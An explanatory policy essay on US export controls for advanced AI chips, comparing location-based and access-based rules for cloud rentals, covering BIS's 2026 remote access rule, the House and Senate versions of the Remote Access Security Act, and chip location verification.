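# Export controls on AI computing power: should they depend on where the chips are or on who can use them?

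## What an export rule attaches to, and where rented computing power fits

Export controls are laws that restrict the sale or shipment of particular goods, software and technical knowledge to other countries. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the controls on civilian goods that also have military uses. It does so through the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), under the authority of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA).

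Since October 2022 the EAR have restricted exports to China of the chips used to train and run large AI models. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the reason is that developers can use such chips to train models that improve the design and use of weapons of mass destruction, other advanced weapons and surveillance systems. Shipping the chips to China requires a licence, but a Chinese company could still use them by opening an account with a cloud provider in another country and running its programs there over the internet. *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), by the law firm Latham & Watkins, traces how Congress came to worry about this "cloud loophole". Such use is usually called remote access, which means using a chip, a dataset or a model over a network from another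 location.

Whether export controls should cover remote access depends on what defines their scope. A location-based definition covers items according to where they are or where someone is sending them, while an access-based definition covers them according to who can use them, wherever they are. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) combined the two in its "remote access rule", *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The rule refers to AI chips as "SI semiconductors" because, following an executive order, US rules now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" for AI. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), BIS describes the aim as bringing the treatment of remote access into line with existing controls on physical shipments.

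### Item, event and test

A regulator writing an export rule has to choose an item to control, an event that triggers the rule, and a test for when that event needs a licence. The test can depend on where the item is going, who receives it, or what the recipient will do with it.

*Part 732* of the EAR, the Bureau of Industry and Security's guide for exporters, lists five facts that determine a company's obligations: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it, what they will do with it, and what else they do (financing a weapons project, for example). BIS first published this part in 1996, and these questions make sense only if an item is being sent to someone.

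An exporter starts by finding the item on the Commerce Control List, where each entry has a classification number and one or more reasons for control. The exporter then looks up the destination in a table called the Country Chart. An X in the relevant cell means that the shipment needs a licence unless an exception covers it. Some entries, including 3A090 for advanced AI chips, list their destinations directly instead of using the chart. The destinations for 3A090 include Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. China is in that group, and for export control purposes China includes Hong Kong, as the law firm Morrison Foerster notes in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026). The chip rules treat Macau the same way. Separate prohibitions on certain end users and end uses apply even when the destination alone would not require a licence,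 and they also cover ordinary goods that have no entry on the list.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 734.13 Export* (2016) defines an export as "an actual shipment or transmission out of the United States", in any manner, so emailing a controlled file abroad counts, as does shipping a crate. A reexport is a shipment or transmission from one foreign country to another. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance on reexports* (2015) explains that a US-made item stays under the EAR however many times it changes hands, which is why BIS can regulate reexports. Some foreign-made goods also come under the EAR, if they contain enough controlled US content or if their makers relied on certain US technology.

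An in-country transfer takes place inside a single foreign country. The 2015 guidance described it as a shipment, transmission or release from one person to another. In *§ 734.16 Transfer (in-country)* (2016), the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) defined it as "a change in end use or end user", without mentioning movement. A server can therefore be transferred without leaving its rack, if one company takes it over from another. It is harder to say whether someone who only rents time on the server becomes its end user.

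If a company in California shows controlled technical information to a Chinese engineer in its own office, the EAR treat this as a "deemed export" to China, even though nothing crosses a border, because the relevant country is the engineer's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. The same disclosure in a third country is a deemed reexport. The concept covers source code and "technology", meaning technical information, but not compiled programs or hardware. If the engineer runs a program on a controlled chip and learns nothing about how to build the chip, no deemed export has taken place under the 2016 definition.

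For spacecraft, the definition of an export also includes transferring registration, control or ownership to a foreign person, even if the spacecraft is not shipped anywhere. BIS has thus already treated a change of control as an export in itself, for a kind of item that its owners operate remotely. The definition has no such clause for chips.

### Measuring the chip

Not every chip matters for AI, and BIS needs a way to pick out those that do. Its measure is total processing performance (TPP), which the 2023 rule defines as

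TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

added up over all the processing units on the chip. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and AI models spend most of their computing on steps of this kind. The 2 is in the formula because datasheets conventionally count each such step as two operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers that go into the multiplication. Shorter numbers are coarser, but a chip gets through more of them in a second. Where a chip handles several lengths, the one that yields the highest TPP counts.

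Take Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip that the company announced in 2022. The datasheet for its most powerful version gives a peak of 3,958 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data, and the BIS formula excludes the shortcut. Without it the rate is half as high, 1,979 trillion operations, or 989.5 MacTOPS. The result is

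TPP = 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832.

At 16 bits the H100 runs half as fast on numbers twice as long, so its TPP comes out the same.

The main threshold in entry 3A090 is a TPP of 4,800, and the H100's TPP is more than three times that. The entry also covers chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their "performance density" is at least 5.92. Performance density is TPP divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic circuits in square millimetres, so a manufacturer cannot easily avoid the rule by cutting the same silicon into smaller chips. A second tier, with lower density limits, covers weaker data-centre chips. The entry excludes chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres, which exempts most gaming hardware.

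For a group of chips, BIS adds up the individual figures to get an aggregate TPP. Two thousand H100s have an aggregate TPP of 31,664,000. TPP is a rate, like horsepower, so a chip has the same TPP whether its owner runs it day and night or a customer rents it for an afternoon.

### Ways to compute in someone else's data centre

A company can use chips in another firm's data centre in roughly four ways. In colocation, the customer buys its own servers and places them in the other firm's building, which supplies space, power, cooling and a network connection. With infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the customer rents computing power, logging in to servers the provider owns and running its own software on them. With a managed service, the provider also operates the software, such as a system for training models, and the customer supplies data and settings. Finally, the customer can send a question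 or a document to a finished model and receive an answer.

| Arrangement | Who owns the chips | Who runs the software | Who controls the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colocation | Customer | Customer | Customer |
| IaaS | Provider | Customer | Customer |
| Managed service | Provider | Provider, apart from any code the customer brings | Usually the customer, within the provider's system |
| Finished model | Provider or its supplier | Provider | Provider |

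The older export terms apply easily to colocation. The customer takes delivery of the chips, so there is a shipment, a recipient and an address, even if the owner of the building never logs in to the machines. With IaaS, the provider receives the shipment, perhaps years before the renter becomes a customer, and no chip moves when the renter logs in.

BIS has held since 2009 that a provider of computing capacity supplies a service and does not export anything. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, concluded in 2023 that the EAR's controls on items, end uses and end users therefore did not cover cloud computing, because they applied only to goods, software and technology. That left the controls on what "US persons" may do to support certain activities, which BIS had not extended to cloud services. In a 2014 opinion on software, BIS reasoned similarly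 that customers who use a program in the cloud without downloading it receive no export. Latham & Watkins credits that opinion with letting the online software industry grow without treating each customer interaction as a potential export.

Providers also differ in how much they can see. An IaaS provider knows how many chips an account is using and can cut the account off, but the customer chooses the software, and the provider does not ordinarily inspect it. The operator of a managed service knows what kind of job is running, and a company that offers a finished model handles every request with its own software. Apart from colocation, IaaS gives the customer the most freedom and the provider the least information. Most of the argument about remote access is about IaaS.

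A "provider" may be several firms. One may own the building, another may own the servers, and a third may resell the capacity. Each may be in a different country.

### Four tests

A regulator who wants to bring rented computing power under an export rule has four tests to choose from, alone or in combination.

Export rules have traditionally attached to where the chip is. CSET pointed out that the rules at the time did not stop a Chinese cloud company from buying advanced chips for a data centre in the United States, such as Alibaba Cloud's in Virginia, because those chips were not going to China.

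An export rule can also depend on where the user is. CSET examined a control on any cloud service that gives a user located in China access to an advanced chip. Taken literally, such a rule would no longer apply to a Chinese company's engineers once they flew to Singapore, but it would apply to a Dutch company's engineers visiting Shanghai.

A regulator can avoid that oddity by basing the rule on who the user is or belongs to. Deemed export rules already do this for individuals, using their citizenship or permanent residency rather than their location. For companies, the regulator could use the place of incorporation, ownership, or a headquarters test, which treats a company as restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in a listed country.

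Finally, the rule can depend on what the computing is for. The remote access rule makes an exception for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products for online shoppers or posts for social media users. Purpose changes more easily than the other facts, because the same chips can run a recommender system in the morning and train a language model in the afternoon.

A test still needs an event to attach to, and lawmakers and BIS approach this differently. The Remote Access Security Act (RASA), a bill the House of Representatives passed in January 2026, would let BIS regulate remote access as an event in its own right, alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers. BIS's remote access rule keeps those three existing events and makes the licence for a shipment or transfer of chips depend on who will later use them.

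### A laboratory in Shanghai

Suppose that a laboratory in Shanghai develops AI models and wants to use 2,000 advanced chips. It rents them as raw computing power, in one of three ways:

- (a) from a data centre in Malaysia that belongs to a Singaporean company;
- (b) from a data centre in Virginia;
- (c) through its own subsidiary in Singapore, which signs the contract with a data centre and passes the computing power on to its parent.

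If BIS goes by where the chips are, it has to ask which country the data centre is in and whether anyone shipped the chips there from abroad. In (a) the chips crossed a border into Malaysia, and in (b) they are in the United States. In (c) BIS would need to know which data centre the subsidiary rents from, and the subsidiary's own address wouldn't matter.

If the rule depends on where the user sits, the location that matters in (a) and (b) is Shanghai, because the people at the keyboards are there. In (c) they could be in Singapore, or in Shanghai and connecting through the subsidiary's network, in which case the data centre's operator might see only a Singaporean IP address.

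If the rule depended on who the user is, BIS would have to decide whose identity counts. The laboratory itself is the customer in (a) and (b), but the contract in (c) names a Singaporean company with a parent in Shanghai. BIS would also have to decide whether to consider only the company that uses the chips, or also the Singaporean owner of the Malaysian data centre, which holds them.

To determine purpose, BIS would ask whether the laboratory is training a new model, running a finished one or doing something unrelated to AI, and who will use the results. The rental contract may not show this in any of the three cases. A provider of raw computing power would have to ask the customer or infer the answer from the machines' activity.

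## The case for defining scope by where the chips are

BIS needs fewer facts to apply a rule based on where the chips are than to apply any alternative. It has to know what the chip is and which country it is going to, but not who rents the chip later, who owns that customer or what the customer is computing. For most of the history of cloud computing, BIS considered only the chip and its destination, and it explained why in two letters.

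### The opinions of 2009 and 2014

BIS (2009) addressed rented computing in an advisory opinion, a letter explaining how the EAR apply to the facts an enquirer has described. The enquirer had asked about grid computing and cloud computing, which were then new. Grid computing ran a customer's program on loosely connected machines in different places, and cloud computing did much the same with more closely connected ones. Customers used both over the internet, and the provider could not see what they ran.

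BIS replied that the EAR did not cover the service of providing computing capacity, because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user". But a provider that sent the user controlled software, or an unpublished manual for the system, would be exporting the software or the manual. The user might export the results of a calculation, but BIS did not regard the provider as their exporter. Because the service lay outside the EAR, the provider had no duty to ask about the customer's nationality.

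BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (2014) extended this reasoning to software. Exporters need a licence to send certain encryption programs to government users in many countries. BIS advised that no licence is needed if those users run the program on a server in the United States. They send in their data and get processed data back, and the program stays on the server.

The result is odd, because an official who is not allowed to receive a copy of the program may still use it all day. Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* observed that such a user works with the software "in exactly the same fashion" as with an installed copy. A defender of the opinion can reply that a user can duplicate an installed copy or take it offline, while a cloud user has nothing left once the provider closes the account. A laboratory that rents a chip likewise cannot resell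 it or build it into a weapon, as an owner could.

The 2009 letter also had limits that people tend to omit when citing it. BIS said that cloud services are subject to a separate restriction on what US persons may do to support weapons programmes. A US provider needs a licence if it knows its service will directly assist the development of chemical or biological weapons anywhere, or of missiles in certain countries.

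BIS also addressed computers shipped under License Exception APP. This exception let exporters send certain machines abroad without an individual licence, provided that nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria did not use them, in person or remotely. BIS held that the condition still applied to a machine that became part of a cloud service, unless the provider could not tell which customer was using which machine. BIS thus accepted that it could attach a condition about remote users to a shipment, even though the same letter put rentals outside the EAR. A provider that reserves 2,000 chips for one customer's training run can tell which machines that customer is using.

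Latham & Watkins note that BIS based its opinions on particular facts and did not intend them as a complete set of rules for cloud computing.

### The argument from the statute

Those who favour a location-based definition argue that ECRA requires BIS to use one. BIS cannot override the statute by revising its own regulations.

The U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4801* defines an "item" as a commodity, software or technology, and "technology" as including information necessary for developing, producing or using an item. ECRA defines an export much as the EAR do, and both definitions include deemed exports. *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4812* requires the President to control exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items.

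Export Law Blog's *BIS Considers Imposing Export Controls on Remote Access* argues from these words that computing power is beyond BIS's reach. A chip is a commodity, but the renter never receives it. According to the blog, the renter doesn't receive technology for the "use" of the chip either, because BIS said in 2004 that merely operating a machine does not count. The foreign user has to receive information covering all six activities in the EAR's definition of "use": operation, installation, maintenance, repair, overhaul and refurbishing. The blog concludes that a control on remote access would be "a departure from a longstanding policy" and that there is no loophole to close.

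If the gap is in BIS's own rules, the agency can close it by amending them, but if Congress never gave BIS power over rentals, only Congress can grant it.

Two further points favour the blog's reading. First, Congress did give the President power over some services, but in a separate clause on the activities of US persons. That clause covers work relating to nuclear explosives, missiles, chemical and biological weapons, certain nuclear and chemical plants, and foreign military, security or intelligence services. It does not list renting out computing power to an ordinary company. Second, Latham & Watkins quote Senator Dave McCormick, a supporter of RASA, the bill that would add remote access to BIS's powers, as saying that BIS "has no authority to require a license" for such access under current law.

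The blog treats the 2009 opinion as an interpretation of the statute, but BIS cited only its own regulations in that letter, and Congress did not pass ECRA until nine years later. ECRA's definition of an export also begins with "includes", which usually introduces examples rather than a complete list. And under both ECRA and the EAR, a new end user is enough for an in-country transfer, so if renters count as end users, a new tenant in a Malaysian data centre could trigger one. Taken literally, however, that reading would regulate every rental, even of a single chip for an hour, which nobody at BIS suggested in the years after 2009.

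The more serious difficulty for the blog's argument is that the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4813* allows the Commerce Department to impose conditions on both US and foreign persons when it licenses an export. BIS can therefore license 2,000 chips to a company on the condition that it does not rent them to certain customers, without calling the rental an export. The statute also authorises "any other action" necessary to carry it out, but that phrase probably adds little here, since an action that carries out a law on exports still has to concern exports.

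*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace review of the arguments, says that BIS already had this power over foreign data centres that use US chips and had chosen not to exercise it. So Senator McCormick's statement was too broad.

The text of ECRA therefore strongly supports the case against regulating the act of logging in, but gives only weak grounds for objecting when a shipment is refused or made conditional because of who will log in later. The Bureau of Industry and Security began controlling shipments on that basis in November 2026, and called its new control "a logical extension of existing controls". In *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the law firm Wiley judges that the rule considerably narrows the 2009 position but does not fully overturn it.

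### Shipments leave a trail

Even if Congress gave BIS every power it needed, chips would remain easier to police than accounts. A shipment is a single event with a seller, a carrier, a customs declaration and a named recipient, and the goods have serial numbers. Two thousand H100s, at the usual eight per server, fill 250 servers, which an inspector can find and count in a data hall. ECRA's enforcement powers suit this work because they let officials monitor shipments and inspect, detain or seize goods.

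A rental can begin within minutes and end the same day. A customer can split it among several accounts or providers. The records belong to private companies, often in countries where BIS has few staff. Export Law Blog asks how BIS would ever learn that Chinese engineers were using a server farm in a remote jurisdiction, and adds that powerful computers are now all over the world.

This contrast is less sharp for the rentals that matter most. A company that trains a large model needs thousands of chips for weeks or months, and Tan notes that Chinese customers often reserve capacity in Southeast Asia for five to seven years. Contracts of that size leave records too. Shipping papers can be false, and a recipient in Malaysia can ship the chips elsewhere. Tan also cites assessments by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, showing that checks on hardware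 alone already strain BIS's resources. That finding supports both sides, because BIS does not have firm control of the chips and has even less capacity to start monitoring accounts.

When the Bureau of Industry and Security distrusts the paperwork from a country, it can require a licence for exports to that country as well, a remedy that still depends on location. In the same November rule, it added a licence requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It cited the risk of diversion, meaning that someone would send the chips on to a forbidden destination.

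The remedy is blunt, because a bank in Kuala Lumpur that wants the chips for its own use needs a licence just as a data centre that rents to customers in Shanghai does. BIS softened the requirement by exempting companies headquartered in the United States that meet certain reporting conditions. The exemption depends on who receives the chips as well as where they go.

### Checking where a chip is

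If export controls depend on location, a regulator would want to know where a chip is on delivery and afterwards. Satellite positioning is of little help because the signals barely penetrate a data centre and an owner could fake them. A chip's location can also be estimated from the time a message takes to reach it, which is harder to fake.

The method needs a server at a known place and a secret key that the manufacturer has built into the chip. The server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, which shows that this particular chip replied and that nobody prepared the answer in advance. The server measures the time *t* between sending and receiving. Since nothing travels faster than light, the distance *d* to the chip has an upper limit:

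*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond. Each millisecond of waiting therefore allows for at most 150 kilometres of distance. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two thirds of the speed of light, so in practice the figure is nearer 100.

Suppose a server in Singapore sends a signal to a chip that is meant to be just across the strait in Malaysia, and gets a reply in 2 milliseconds. The chip is then no more than 300 kilometres away. It cannot be in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, because the round trip would take some 25 milliseconds even in a straight line at the speed of light.

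A fast reply proves that the chip is near, because its owner can delay the reply but cannot speed it up. A slow reply proves nothing, because the delay may come from detours and queues on the internet or from the time the chip needs to compute its signature. Five milliseconds of such delay add 750 kilometres to the chip's maximum possible distance. That hardly matters for telling Malaysia from China, but it matters over short distances. Taipei is only about 250 kilometres from Fuzhou on the Chinese coast, so a server in Taipei would need a reply in under 1.7 milliseconds to rule out Fuzhou. A regulator would therefore have to place its servers close to the data centres it wanted to check.

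The method fails if someone extracts the key from the chip, because a different machine near the server could then give the answers. It also fails for data centres with no outside connection, where the regulator would still need inspectors.

Congress has been working on a requirement of this kind since May 2025, when members introduced the Chip Security Act. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. Within a year of enactment, the Commerce Secretary would have to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips going to or moving within foreign countries. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks, as far as practicable, on whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Timed signals or periodic audits at the buyer's site could each satisfy this, and the Commerce Department would choose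 the method.

Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that regularly scheduled audits give smugglers time to hide violations, and that nuclear inspectors come at random or at short notice for this reason. The objection is sound, so the law's strength would depend largely on which mechanism the department picked.

The chip industry has questioned whether the technology works. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor of the bill, that they could implement the measures, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays an interview in MIT Technology Review. Foster said that Nvidia put nothing in writing,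 and the company did not respond to requests for comment.

By December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that lawmakers were moving it into the annual defence bill with two other export control measures aimed at China. On 3 December, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) reported that the chair of the Senate Banking Committee had signalled his support for the first time. *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) attributes the late momentum to both parties' criticism of Nvidia's chief executive, including over whether the company's leadership had complied with export law.

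On 8 December the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the defence bill. The same day AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the House's bill contained all three acts and that Congress was on track to pass them within days.

Location checks would make a location-based rule much harder to evade by smuggling chips. They would not help control remote rentals, because a chip's location is the same whoever is using it.

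### Reasons to leave rentals alone

A supporter of the location-based definition can accept this and still argue that the United States does better by letting Chinese companies rent computing power. Tan collects the main arguments for allowing it without fully endorsing them.

A provider that rents out computing power can close a customer's account in an afternoon if relations with China worsen or the customer turns out to work for the Chinese military, whereas a chip shipped to China cannot be recovered. But this does not undo the computing the customer has already done. A laboratory can copy a finished model to its own machines before the account closes and run it on far fewer chips than it needed for training.

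Someone also has to order the provider to cut off access. Under a purely location-based rule, BIS cannot make a Singaporean provider drop a tenant, although it could threaten the provider's future supply of chips. The argument from reversibility thus works best if BIS also has some authority over access, which supporters of a purely location-based rule want to avoid.

Rentals also earn money and keep customers on US technology. Nvidia argues that broad access ties foreign developers to the American ecosystem. Data centre owners would have to pay for the checks an access rule requires, and some might buy Chinese chips to avoid them. Tan reports a forecast that colocation in Southeast Asia will grow 42 per cent faster than in the rest of the world over the next five to seven years. Tan also suggests that countries there might drop US technical standards along with US chips.

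For now this threat is weak, because Chinese suppliers have few AI chips to spare for export. Advocates of access controls also dispute that renting creates loyalty. They argue that renting helps Chinese developers match American models sooner, and perhaps more cheaply, and then take customers from the American companies. Lock-in also seems doubtful because, as Tan notes, Beijing increasingly requires its technology companies to adopt domestic chips. The market-share argument is more convincing about data centre owners in Malaysia, who can choose their supplier, than about their Chinese tenants.

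There may also be an intelligence benefit. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows the US government to collect information from American cloud providers about foreigners abroad. Providers generally say they do not monitor what customers run, but they have the technical means to do so. If a Chinese laboratory trains its models on an American company's cloud, US agencies may be able to learn how good those models are, which would be harder if the laboratory used its own machines.

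But Chinese companies can work this out too. Tan thinks they probably prefer data centres in third countries because Washington can collect less intelligence there. If so, the United States would see little of the work it most wants to monitor. Tan leaves open how valuable the intelligence is, and the public has no way to find out.

The last argument is about timing. A cut-off would hurt most if it came suddenly, when Chinese AI had become a more immediate danger. Tan writes that the administration "can pull this lever only once". After that, Chinese companies would stop relying on foreign clouds and Beijing would speed up its own chip production.

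China could also retaliate. In 2025, the United States extended export controls to the majority-owned subsidiaries of listed Chinese companies. China's Ministry of Commerce restricted exports of rare earths, partly over that extension and partly over US tariffs. Both sides suspended their measures under a one-year truce. China still makes 93 per cent of the world's magnets, which the US defence industry depends on.

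Saving this leverage for later makes sense only if it lasts, and it may be weakening. Beijing has responded coolly to offers of Nvidia's H200 chips and is reportedly considering its own limits on chip imports. If China is going to reduce its dependence anyway, the threat weakens each year the United States waits. The threat also doesn't require a ban. Tan points out that giving BIS the authority could help in negotiations, even if the agency never used it.

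Tan wrote in May 2026, and BIS began to use the lever in November. It is doing so through licences it reviews case by case, so it can still tighten or relax the pressure somewhat. But Chinese companies have now been warned, so BIS can no longer take them by surprise.

### The laboratory in Shanghai, by location

With a purely location-based test, BIS can decide the three versions of the Shanghai laboratory's rental quickly.

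In (a), the relevant event is the delivery of the chips to Malaysia. Before November 2026, BIS did not in practice require a licence for that. Now it does, and the exemption for American companies does not cover a Singaporean owner. But the requirement exists because the chips might leave Malaysia, and it would apply equally if every tenant were Malaysian. Once the chips are lawfully in place, the laboratory can rent all 2,000 of them without triggering any further requirement.

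In (b), the chips are in Virginia and stay there, so nobody exports them. No in-country transfer takes place either, because ECRA uses that term only for changes within a foreign country.

In (c), the answer is the same as in (a) if the data centre is in Malaysia and the same as in (b) if it is in Virginia. Using a shell company doesn't change the answer, because the rule doesn't depend on who the customer is. BIS could decide all three cases from shipping records, and timed signals could confirm that the chips were still in Malaysia while the laboratory trained its model on them.

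## The case for defining scope by who can use the chips

In all three versions of its rental, the laboratory in Shanghai ends up with a trained model. Supporters of an access-based definition therefore argue that blocking the sale of a chip but allowing its rental defeats the purpose of the restriction. BIS restricts advanced chips because of what people can compute with them, and a model that helps design weapons is equally dangerous whether its developers trained it in Malaysia or in Shanghai.

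### The argument from consistency

Representative Bill Huizenga argued in the January 2026 House debate on RASA that "you can't buy it, so you shouldn't be able to rent it either" (Congressional Record, *Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Senator Tom Cotton, a cosponsor of the Senate version, wrote to the Treasury Secretary that a data centre's location should not determine whether safeguards apply, according to CBS News' *Cotton presses Bessent to close U.S. data center loophole for Chinese firms* (2026).

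Nvidia, the largest seller of the chips, accepts the premise that using chips remotely is largely the same as possessing them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that there is "largely no difference" between the two, according to Rogelberg (2026) in *U.S. lawmakers crack down on smuggled chips*. Huang added that remote access was "a feature of the last policy" and not a loophole in it.

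Chinese companies rent enough computing power for the inconsistency to matter. In a letter to Senate leaders, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and three other signatories cited a press report that Tencent, which could not buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips, had secured the use of 15,000 of them through Datasection, a Japanese cloud provider. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, discusses reports that China could rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s. That would raise its total access to advanced AI computing by about 60 per cent.

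The argument shows that the rules for sales and rentals should match, but they would also match if BIS allowed both. Someone who wants to sell the chips to China can accept Huang's premise and conclude that the ban on sales is pointless. The argument is therefore strongest against a government that has already decided the computing is dangerous enough to block sales, as the US government has for its most advanced chips. It also depends on renting being nearly as useful as owning, which is a factual question.

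BIS has used access as a trigger for export controls before. Latham & Watkins describe a 2016 rule under which storing controlled technical files abroad does not count as an export if the company uses end-to-end encryption and does not intentionally store the files in a D:5 country. The export occurs when the company gives someone abroad the password or decryption key. The parallel with chips is imperfect because someone with the key can keep a copy of the file, while someone who rents chips keeps only the results of the computing.

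### The House bill, clause by clause

RASA would add a definition of remote access to ECRA and insert the term into the parts of the statute that give BIS its powers over exports. It would not ban any rental. In H.R. 2683, the version the House passed, remote access is "access on a purposeful, knowing, reckless, or negligent basis" by a foreign person who is using an item under US jurisdiction, through a network connection, from somewhere other than where the item is. The definition applies only if the Commerce Secretary has determined that use of the item could pose a serious risk to US national security or foreign policy.

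According to Latham & Watkins, BIS generally understands "under US jurisdiction" to mean everything subject to the EAR. The phrase therefore covers an H100 in Malaysia as well as one in Virginia, but it also covers ordinary software that isn't listed on the Commerce Control List.

The four mental states come from criminal law. People act purposefully if they intend a result, and knowingly if they are aware of what they are doing. They are reckless if they disregard a risk they know about, and negligent if they miss a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed. Recklessness and negligence would be useful standards against a cloud provider that suspects a customer of fronting for someone else and does not ask, or that overlooks obvious signs. However, the definition applies them to the foreign person's access, not the provider's conduct, and it seems implausible that anyone would log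 in to 2,000 chips through negligence. BIS would probably have to spell out the provider's duty of care in its own regulations.

Congress ended the definition with a proviso that it does not lower the mental state prosecutors must prove for criminal liability, which under ECRA is wilfulness. A negligent violation would therefore not be a crime, but it could still bring civil penalties.

The finding of serious risk concerns the use of an item, not a particular user. The Secretary could make a single finding for all chips in entry 3A090, after which any foreign customer's log-in to such a chip would count as remote access, whether the customer was Tencent or the University of Toronto. BIS could then require licences from some customers but not others. Still, the finding makes the bill narrower than the draft introduced in April 2025, U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act*, which had no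 risk finding and would have let the Secretary add "any other form of access" by regulation.

The bill adds remote access alongside exports, reexports and in-country transfers in ECRA's provisions on policy, presidential authority, licensing, penalties and enforcement, rather than changing ECRA's definition of "export" to include it. Changing the definition would have made BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions wrong, and rules written for shipments might have immediately applied to log-ins. Under the bill, a rental would remain a service, as BIS held in 2009, but BIS could require a licence for it. The Commerce Department could also penalize offenders by barring them from using controlled items remotely or providing such use to others, just as it can now bar offenders from exporting.

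Under this structure, nothing would change for cloud customers on the day the bill became law. Latham & Watkins point out that BIS would first have to issue regulations saying which items it covers, who needs a licence and how it will judge applications. The department would have to keep one committee in each chamber informed of its plans, but would not need the committees' approval.

The House passed the bill on 12 January 2026 by 369 votes to 22, after the Foreign Affairs Committee had approved it by 51 to 0. Nobody spoke against it in the floor debate. The margin is good evidence that members want BIS to have power over rentals, but weaker evidence that they considered how broad the definition is. Representative Michael Baumgartner, a cosponsor, told the House that the bill covered persons from Russia, Iran, North Korea and China. The Senate bill is limited to persons from those countries,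 but the House bill covered every foreign person.

### The Senate's narrower text

Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden introduced their version, S. 3519, in December 2025. McCormick says in his office's *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025) that possession and remote access should "face equivalent scrutiny". But the bill, the U.S. Congress' *Remote Access Security Act* (2025), sets more conditions for regulating remote access than the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) sets for regulating exports.

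| | House bill (H.R. 2683) | Senate bill (S. 3519) |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Anything subject to the EAR | Items on the Commerce Control List |
| Users | Any foreign person | A "foreign person of concern" |
| User's location | Anywhere except where the item is | The same, but also outside the United States |
| Service | Any network connection | IaaS only |
| Risk | Use of the item "could pose" a serious risk | Use of the item "has demonstrated" a serious risk |
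| Mental states | Purposeful, knowing, reckless or negligent | None stated |
| Expiry | None | Ten years after enactment |

Foreign persons of concern include the governments of China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and entities located in those countries. Foreign branches and subsidiaries of companies headquartered there are also included. The last category is any person "subject to the jurisdiction" of one of these governments. The bill does not define that phrase, so it is unclear whether it includes a Chinese citizen who lives in Berlin.

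The risk test may be harder to meet than the sponsors intended. The bill's examples include training a model that makes biological weapons substantially easier to design, or one that finds and exploits software flaws automatically. If "has demonstrated" means that someone must already have used the chips this way, BIS would have to wait for the harm it is trying to prevent. It would also need evidence of what customers had run, which providers do not normally monitor. The House wording avoids the wait by giving the Secretary more discretion.

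IAPS's main objection is that the bill covers only IaaS. The bill takes its definition from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which distinguishes IaaS from Platform as a Service (PaaS) and Software as a Service (SaaS). PaaS customers build or run their own applications with the provider's environment and tools, while SaaS customers use the provider's finished application. A company that trains a model on a managed platform would therefore fall outside the Senate text, even if it used the same chips for as many hours as a company renting bare machines.

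The criticism is sound, because a provider could escape the rule by adding a layer of its own software. IAPS proposes to include PaaS, particularly managed services that let a customer "develop, train, fine-tune, or operate" an AI model. The word "operate" would also cover a customer who runs somebody else's finished model on a managed platform, which is close to SaaS.

### The bills in December 2026

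Neither version of RASA has become law. PolicySoup's tracker, *Remote Access Security Act*, lists the Senate bill as still with the Senate Banking Committee. RASA is also not one of the three chip acts in the House's annual defence bill. In January 2026, the law firm Baker McKenzie judged that the bill was probably not important enough to get time for a normal Senate debate, but might pass by unanimous consent. If the Senate does not act before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again, as they did after the House passed an earlier bill in September 2024 and the Senate let it lapse.

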